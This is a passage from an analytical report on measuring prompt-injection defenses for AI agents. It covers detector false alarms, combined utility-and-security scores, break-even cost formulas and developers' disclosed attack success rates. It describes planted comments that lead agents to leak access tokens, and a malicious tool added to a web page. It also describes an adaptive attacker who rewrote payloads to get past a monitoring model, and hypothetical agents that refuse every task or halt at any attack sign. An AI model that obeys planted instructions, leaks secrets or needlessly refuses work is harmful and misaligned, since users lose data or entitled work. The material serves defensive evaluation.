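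New tools can also raise the false-positive rate. When the researchers hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, the detector that reads tool sequences flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. Even if it still caught every attack, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be below 3%. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this, keeping the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

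Detectors that screen text have a similar problem. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them on three benchmarks, each time setting the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard had the best detection rate on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, catching 95.1% of the attacks, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. If 2% of inputs were attacks, about 66% of the inputs PIGuard flagged would be attacks at its BIPIA detection rate, and about 4% at its AgentDojo rate.

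PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which probably accounts for its high score on that benchmark. The data also included most of InjecAgent's attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's instructions inside the output of a shop's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text that looked like tool output. Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the parts of its training data he searched.

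### From one false alarm to a blocked task

Agents read many pieces of text in each task, and each piece could trigger a false alarm. Liu measured how often this happens by replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. The replay contained no attacks, so every alert was false. He counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds.

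| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
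| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

Many of the flagged outputs don't look suspicious. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum attack score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. Tests on ordinary prose can miss this problem. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. However, detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other, so Liu considers this behavior fairly stable.

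The best results in the table are encouraging but not precise enough for field conditions. AgentDojo supplied only 339 clean outputs, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%. To show that a detector flags fewer than one clean page in 124,000, a tester would need to run it on about 372,000 clean pages without a false alarm. Ordinary pages are plentiful and small detectors need little compute, so false-positive rates should be much easier to measure at realistic scale than attack success rates, although someone would have to check the flagged pages for real attacks.

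Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, show how small error rates add up on web pages. They combined five text detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. The combination flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. Their sample had an average of 6.7 such segments per page, so if false alarms are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

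By the same reasoning, an agent that read ten such pages would face at least one false alarm in about 81% of its tasks. The true figures are probably somewhat lower because false alarms tend to cluster. In the replay of AgentDojo tasks, for example, PIGuard would have blocked about 70% of tasks if its false alarms were independent, but it blocked 60%.

Combining detectors brought no benefit for attacks planted in comments. The best single detector, PromptArmor, caught 60.7% of those attacks and flagged 0.25% of harmless segments. The combination caught the same 60.7% but flagged ten times as many harmless segments. A majority vote among the detectors raised no false alarms but missed every one of these attacks.

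### What false alarms do to an agent's work

If every alert stops the task, false alarms directly reduce clean utility. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks without a detector, and the detector blocks tasks regardless of whether the agent would have completed them. Blocking 2.1% of tasks, as the larger Prompt Guard 2 did on AgentDojo, would lower utility to 78.3%. Blocking 59.8%, as PIGuard did, would lower it to 32%. Attacks in one task out of 4,100 lowered utility by only 0.005 percentage points in the earlier example. But a detector's main purpose is to prevent theft and damage, so lost utility alone isn't enough to decide whether to use one.

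The developer could instead pass each alert to the user, but people may stop reading warnings that are nearly always false. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a security system or turn it off. Some evidence suggests that users of coding agents approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure doesn't show how often users would approve a harmful one. But someone who has approved the last hundred requests may not read the next one carefully.

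Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these permission requests with an automatic classifier. This reduces interruptions but doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may block harmless actions and let some risky ones through. If it keeps blocking the agent's actions, the user eventually gets a permission request anyway.

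### When low precision is good enough

A detector with low precision can still be worth using if each alert is cheap to check and a missed attack is expensive. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, make this argument about fraudsters who impersonate people on voice and video calls. The arithmetic also applies to agents. They imagine 100,000 calls and a defense that stops 90% of the attacks:

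| Share of calls that are attacks | Harmless calls left alone | Attacks stopped | Harmless calls interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the second row, the defense interrupts about 11 harmless calls for each attack it stops. This would be a nuisance if the defense ended the calls, but many companies would accept it if the recipient only had to call back before making a large transfer. Suppose a callback costs $5 of an employee's time. Stopping one attack then costs about $60 in the second row and $560 in the last, much less than a fraudulent transfer of $50,000. In general, an alert is worth checking if its precision times the loss a check would prevent exceeds the cost of the check.

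Ho and colleagues also point out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 calls involve a request for money, and these include all 100 attacks in the second row. Checking only those calls raises the base rate from 0.1% to 2%. With the same error rates, the defense still stops 90 attacks but interrupts only 49 harmless calls, and its precision rises from 8.3% to 65%. An agent's developer could similarly check payments, outgoing messages and deleted files instead of every page the agent reads.

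The number of alerts matters as well as their precision. Google's Gemini CLI project gained about 44 issues and pull requests a day. A detector that catches every attack and flags 1% of harmless items would raise a false alarm there roughly every other day and a real one about every six weeks. Its precision would be only about 5%, but a maintainer could easily check every alert. If a company's agents read 30 million web pages a day, the same detector would raise about 300,000 false alarms a day and 240 real ones. The company would need a second automatic check, a much lower false-positive rate or a narrower set of actions to screen.

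A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The detectors in *WAInjectBench* mostly flagged different harmless segments, so requiring them to agree can reduce false alarms. However, requiring agreement also lost many real detections, because the detectors caught different attacks. Hard negatives, which are harmless segments that resemble attacks, may fool both checks for the same reason.

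Checking only sensitive actions would also miss some attacks. It works for those that end in a payment, a leaked token or a deleted file. But the forged error log in the login-crash example leads only to a wrong answer, and the fake reviews of the Apollo-9 lead only to a bad recommendation, so neither attack has to trigger a sensitive action.

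## How should capability and security be reported together?

Suppose a project's maintainers are choosing between two agents to sort new bug reports. One finishes more tasks, and the other resists more attacks. Evaluators have devised several scores that combine the two qualities, but each can rank agents badly because it ignores part of what happens when an attack is present.

### Four outcomes of an attacked run

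In the login-crash example, 100 runs contained the planted comment. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of them and leaked the token in 8, and 5 runs belong to both groups. These counts determine how often each possible outcome occurred:

| | Token safe | Token leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70 | 5 |
| Task not completed | 22 | 3 |

The usual metrics each merge some of these outcomes. Utility under attack, at 75%, includes runs that produced a correct summary but leaked a token. AgentDojo's stricter version excludes those five runs and gives 70%, but it doesn't distinguish a leak from a harmless failure. The share of runs with a leak, 8%, doesn't depend on whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that never finished a summary could have the same share. It also merges the five leaks that came with a correct summary, which the user has little reason to investigate,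 with the three that came with a failed task.

The 22 safe failures are ambiguous because the agent may have resisted the attack or got lost. Harmless counterparts like those in WebTrap Farm help distinguish these cases.

### Combined scores

AgentDojo reports clean utility, utility under attack and attack success rate as three separate numbers. Agent Security Bench, a benchmark from 2024, combines two of them in a product that it calls net resilient performance:

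clean utility × (1 − attack success rate)

ST-WebAgentBench, also from 2024, tests whether web agents follow policies, such as asking for consent before certain actions. Its main score, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking any policy. If helping an attacker counts as a violation, this score is 70%, the upper left cell of the table above.

Four invented agents show where these measures go wrong:

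| Agent | Clean utility | Attack success rate | Completed safely under attack | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops at any sign of an attack | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Ignores attacks and carries on | 80% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| Capable but easily misled | 95% | 15% | 81% | 81% |

Sorting by attack success rate ranks the agent that refuses every task joint first. The product and completion under policy both correct this by giving that agent zero. But the product doesn't include utility under attack, so it doesn't separate the agent that stops when attacked from the one that carries on with its task. This matters if an attacker wants to shut the agent down, because one hostile comment on a busy thread would be enough.

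Completion under policy does distinguish those two agents. But both it and the product rank the easily misled agent first, even though attackers reach their goal in 15% of its attacked runs. Both scores treat a compromise much like an unfinished task, so the agent's extra capability outweighs its compromises. The product also assumes that every task contains an attack. Few users would accept either assumption when the attacker's goal is to steal an access token. ST-WebAgentBench also reports violations separately, which would show the problem to readers who look beyond the main score.

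AgentDojo's three numbers leave out the least. For the login-crash agent, they show that 70% of attacked runs ended safely with the task done and 8% ended in a leak, so the other 22% must have failed harmlessly. They don't show how often the agent leaked data and still finished the task. An agent that always finishes the task when it leaks, so that its victims notice nothing, would therefore score the same as one that always fails obviously when it leaks.

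### Success after several attempts

Some developers report the chance that at least one of *k* attacks succeeds. This measure is appropriate when an attacker can retry, for example by repeatedly opening issues on a public tracker. If attacks are independent and each succeeds with probability *a*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

The choice of *k* can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent falls for 5% of attempts in every scenario, while another always falls for the attack in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest. With one attempt, the attack success rates are 5% and 20%. With 15 attempts, they are 54% and 20%. The first agent is safer for a user who meets an occasional hostile page, and the second is usually safer against someone who keeps trying.

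Real scenarios differ in difficulty too. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, describes the model's tests and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in those tests, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The reported rate after 200 was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Readers therefore need the measured rates at several values of *k*, because they can't reliably calculate one from another.

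Like the single-attempt rate, these rates also leave out utility.

### How an attack can raise the completion rate

Another weakness of utility under attack is that an attack can raise or lower the number of completed tasks. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found both effects while testing a defense for WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page offer tools directly to an agent. Their attacker is a third-party script, such as one from an advertising company, that adds a malicious tool to an otherwise legitimate page.

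In one test, the attacker put instructions in the tool's description. In the full defense, a second language model that can't call tools reads suspicious material before it reaches the main agent.

| Condition | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 61 of 80 |
| Attack without the defense | 69 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Attack with the full defense | 0 of 80 | 56 of 80 |

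Compared with the attack-free runs, the defense reduces the number of completed tasks by five, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The reduction appears to be ten in the last two rows because the undefended agent did better under attack, rising from 61 tasks to 66. This rise came from the checkout tasks, where the malicious tool had a name that suited the purchase and led the agent through more of the workflow. The rise could be chance judging by the totals alone, but Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.003 for this effect.

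In another test, by contrast, the agent read a page containing an instruction to make a bank transfer, then moved to another page. Without an attack, it completed all 20 tasks. When a partial defense removed the malicious tool but left its earlier output in the conversation, the agent completed only 16. In the other four runs, it treated the leftover text as genuine and stopped to ask the user to confirm a transfer that the attacker had made up. With the full defense, it again completed all 20. Someone who compared the full defense only with the partial one might conclude that it had made the agent more capable.

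Lee and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to compare utility only with attack-free runs. This is good advice for measuring how much a defense reduces utility, but their own comparison doesn't fully isolate that reduction, because the 56 completed tasks come from runs that contained attacks. Running the defended agent without attacks would separate the defense's effect from the attack's. The sample is also small. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the defense's effect extends from a gain of about 7 percentage points to a loss of 20, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the defense preserves utility.

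Evaluators should still publish utility under attack. It shows how badly an attack disrupts the user's work, and they need it to reweight results for settings where attacks are common.

### When is the safer agent worth it?

Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks and has a 20% attack success rate. Agent B, which has an added defense, completes 74% and has a 2% attack success rate. To compare them, let *L* be the cost of one compromise, measured in completed tasks, with *e* again the chance of exposure per task. If a compromise does as much harm as 500 completed tasks do good, *L* is 500. The average net value of a task is then

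utility − *e* × attack success rate × *L*

This comes to 0.80 − 0.20*eL* for A and 0.74 − 0.02*eL* for B. Agent B's utility is lower by 0.06 of a task, but its expected harm is lower by 0.18*eL*, so B is better when *e* × *L* exceeds 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

The same formula shows when to use neither agent. If leaving the tasks undone has a value of zero, B stops being worthwhile when 0.02*eL* exceeds 0.74, that is, when *eL* exceeds 37. The table shows the best choice for several exposure rates from the scenarios above.

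| Chance of exposure per task | Where it might apply | B beats A when *L* exceeds | Best choice at *L* = 10 | At *L* = 1,000 | At *L* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | A typical security benchmark | 0.33 | B | Neither | Neither |
| 1 in 100 | Searches for a contested product | 33 | A | B | Neither |
| 1 in 1,800 | Issues on a project like Gemini CLI | 600 | A | B | Neither |
| 1 in 28,000 | Reading 30 random web pages | 9,300 | A | A | B |
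| 1 in 3.3 million | The average GitHub item | 1.1 million | A | A | A |

Two projects choosing between the same agents, with the same secrets at risk, can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Suppose sorting an issue is worth $1 and a stolen token would cost $10,000, so *L* is 10,000. With one attack per 1,800 issues, *e* × *L* is 5.6 and B is clearly better. At the GitHub average, *e* × *L* is 0.003 and A is better.

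Real defenses can also be compared by their break-even points. In the MetaPI tests on AppWorld, the CaMeL defense stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded half the time, but it reduced clean utility by 49 points. It is worth using when *e* × *L* exceeds about 1. For the defense that Lee and colleagues tested, the break-even value is only about 0.07, or 0.23 if the true utility loss is at the pessimistic end of the interval.

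That low figure holds only for the fixed attacks in the test. Lee and colleagues also tested the defense against an attacker who knew the second model's prompt and learned whether each attack had worked. This attacker got past the defense with 15 of 16 payloads, typically after one rewrite, by relying on the tool's name instead of its description. The defense prevents much less harm against such an attacker, so the break-even point is much higher.

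### What the simple model leaves out

The formula treats utility as a fixed number, which is reasonable when exposure is rare. In the first row of the table, where every task contains an attack, the calculation should instead use each agent's utility under attack. Measurement error also affects the break-even value of *e* × *L*, which would be 0.11 if the true utility gap between A and B were 2 points instead of 6, and 0.56 if the gap were 10 points.

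Attacks differ too much for a single *L* to represent them well. One attack spoils a summary and another steals a token, and an agent may resist one better than the other. An evaluator can account for this by calculating *e* × *a* × *L* for each type of attack and adding the results. But even a correct average may be a poor guide for a small company that couldn't survive the worst case.

Many losses may also occur at once. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarizes it. A company that runs a thousand copies of the same agent can't assume losses will be spread evenly over the years, so it may want a larger safety margin than one based on average losses.

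An evaluator might also record a run as safe even though the run left a false entry in the agent's memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks that act across sessions. Newer studies such as *Plant, Persist, Trigger* do test them, but the four-outcome table would need a column for delayed harm to include their results.

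Defenses also take time and money. Wang and colleagues tested eight of them and found that those that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent. None of the eight combined trustworthy protection, high utility and low delay. An evaluator can subtract the running cost from utility if both use the same units. For example, if an extra model call costs 1% of the value of a task, it lowers net value by 0.01, a sixth of the utility gap between A and B.

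Finally, the case for B is stronger if attackers respond to weakness, because B would then face fewer attacks than A.

### What if nobody knows the cost of a compromise?

A reasonable objection is that *L* can't be known. A stolen token might be useless, or it might let an attacker change software that thousands of companies run. Estimates could differ by a factor of a million, and a developer could choose whichever one favors its product.

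Showing the result over a range of values avoids the need for a single estimate. The choice between A and B depends only on whether *e* × *L* is above or below 0.33, so the maintainers in the Gemini CLI scenario have to decide whether the harm from a stolen token would outweigh the value of 600 sorted issues. If each sorted issue is worth $1, a day spent replacing credentials and checking for damage could easily cost $600. Similarly, reporting a detector's precision over a range of base rates avoids the need to estimate a single base rate.

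Estimates for random browsing range from one exposure in 265,000 tasks to one in 280, so B becomes better than A at a value of *L* somewhere between 93 and 88,000. For an agent whose worst failure is a spoiled summary, *L* might be 10, and A is better across the whole range. If *L* is 1,000, the choice depends on the exposure rate *e*, and a better estimate of *e* would be more useful to the maintainers than another benchmark run.

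There is also a moral objection to putting a compromise and a completed task on the same scale. The person whose private messages leak may not be the person who benefits from the extra tasks. The curve is less helpful here because the people who choose the agent can ignore harm to others. A separate requirement would work better for this kind of harm, such as a maximum attack success rate or a rule that the agent must ask before sending anyone's data. The break-even calculation can then compare the agents that meet the requirement.

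### What developers disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives much of the information needed for such a comparison. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), whose system card also covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they had worked against several models. The attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Anthropic's breakdown implies five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so if the runs are independent, the true single-attempt rate for this set could be from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

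Anthropic also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The tests were run with and without probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Successful attempts, probes off | Scenarios broken, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
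|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 0.42% | 12 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 0.20% | 7 of 40 |

The two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks, where single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. Against Shade with the probes off, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded more than three times as often as those on Opus 5 with thinking. The fixed set also covers work other than coding, which may explain part of the reversal. The size of the difference also depends on the unit, and the same two models are only 31 to 27 apart when counted by scenarios broken.

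Anthropic describes the Shade test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practice on the target's exact setup, and they risk detection if they keep trying. The 9.26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from an ordinary hostile page. It may be closer to the risk from an attacker who has studied a project's public configuration and can post as many issues as they like.

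Both sets of results give attack success rates, but not the number of user tasks completed or how often the probes flagged harmless tool results. Without these figures, a reader can't calculate when the probes are worth using. The probes cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate by 7.2 points. If they also lowered clean utility by one point, they would be worth using when *e* × *L* exceeds about 0.14. With a five-point drop, the threshold would be about 0.7.

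When one of Anthropic's general safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs on the fixed attacks, and in 23% of all runs. The substitution made no clear difference to security, since attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs with it and 0.07% without it. But a user who chose Fable 5.1 for difficult programming may get weaker work from the older model, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

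Changes to a benchmark can also look like changes in a model. The Decoder reported that attackers beat Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Anthropic's later card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the increase.

The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is one independent trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. OpenAI gives a similar warning about a different kind of test. In September it added a note to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

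OpenAI's published tests have become more demanding. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against known injection attacks. By August 2026 it was using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come through the user's own message, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

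Those averages are too close together to be much help in judging which model is safest in practice. Luna has the lowest rate of the three, yet it was the only model that followed any of the real GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay, which also included Terra. An average over a developer's own test environments doesn't necessarily predict which model will do best on a particular job.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so the second is nearly 300 times the first. This gap is easier to see in failure rates than in robustness percentages, and readers can use failure rates directly in the break-even formula.

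Two outside tests cover Google's models. Anthropic reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the lowest of any non-Anthropic model tested. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because Claude ran with its general classifiers on but its injection probes off, while the other models ran with whatever safeguards their public versions have.

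Wu and colleagues tested Google's browser agent, running the same Gemini model, on WebTrap Farm. Injections succeeded in 14.3% of counted cases, and deceptive page designs succeeded in 25.5%. For Anthropic's agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, the rates were 16.7% and 22.1%. Neither test can show whether Google's own safeguards reduce utility, because that requires comparing attack-free runs with the safeguards on and off.

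### A reporting template

The following template would let readers compare agents without accepting the evaluator's view of how common or harmful attacks are. The middle column gives the values for the login-crash agent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Line | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Model, harness, tools, reasoning setting and date | Any of these can change the result |
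| Clean utility | 90 of 100 (83% to 94%) | It largely determines overall utility when attacks are rare |
| Outcomes of attacked runs | 70 done and safe, 5 done and leaked, 3 failed and leaked, 22 failed and safe | Readers can calculate the other metrics and see how many leaks came with a finished task |
| Attack success per exposure | 8 of 80 (5% to 19%) | Readers can combine it with any exposure rate |
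| Attempts allowed | One per run | A persistent attacker may succeed where a single attempt fails |
| Attacker | One handwritten comment, not adapted to the agent | Resistance to fixed attacks may not carry over to adaptive ones |
| Safeguards | None | Results with safeguards on and off separate the model's resistance from the product's |
| Cost of safeguards | None | A defense may block harmless work, add delay or use more tokens |
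| Exposure scenario | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 1,800 issues, August 2025 to September 2026 | Exposure is often the most uncertain input, and it can change |
| Break-even point | Better than no agent while *e* × *L* is below 9 | Readers can apply their own estimate of the harm |

The first line is important because the harness can matter as much as the model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o resisted 84% of attacks in the Agent-E harness and 43% in Skyvern 2.0. Settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that some Claude runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The benchmark's version also belongs on the first line, as the two figures for Opus 5 show.

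A developer who tests several kinds of attack should report outcomes, attack success and attempts separately for each kind. An overall average would hide the difference between an agent that is slightly vulnerable to every kind of attack and one that resists all injections but treats every forged error log as real.

Evaluators already collect the data for most of the entries. The main extra work is running the clean tasks with the safeguards on as well as off, which requires no attacker or planted text.

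If a headline or product page has room for only three numbers, the most useful would be clean utility with the safeguards on, attack success per exposure against the strongest attacker tested, and the value of *e* × *L* at which the safeguards become worth using. If A is the unprotected version and B is the protected one, those numbers would be 74%, 2% and 0.33.
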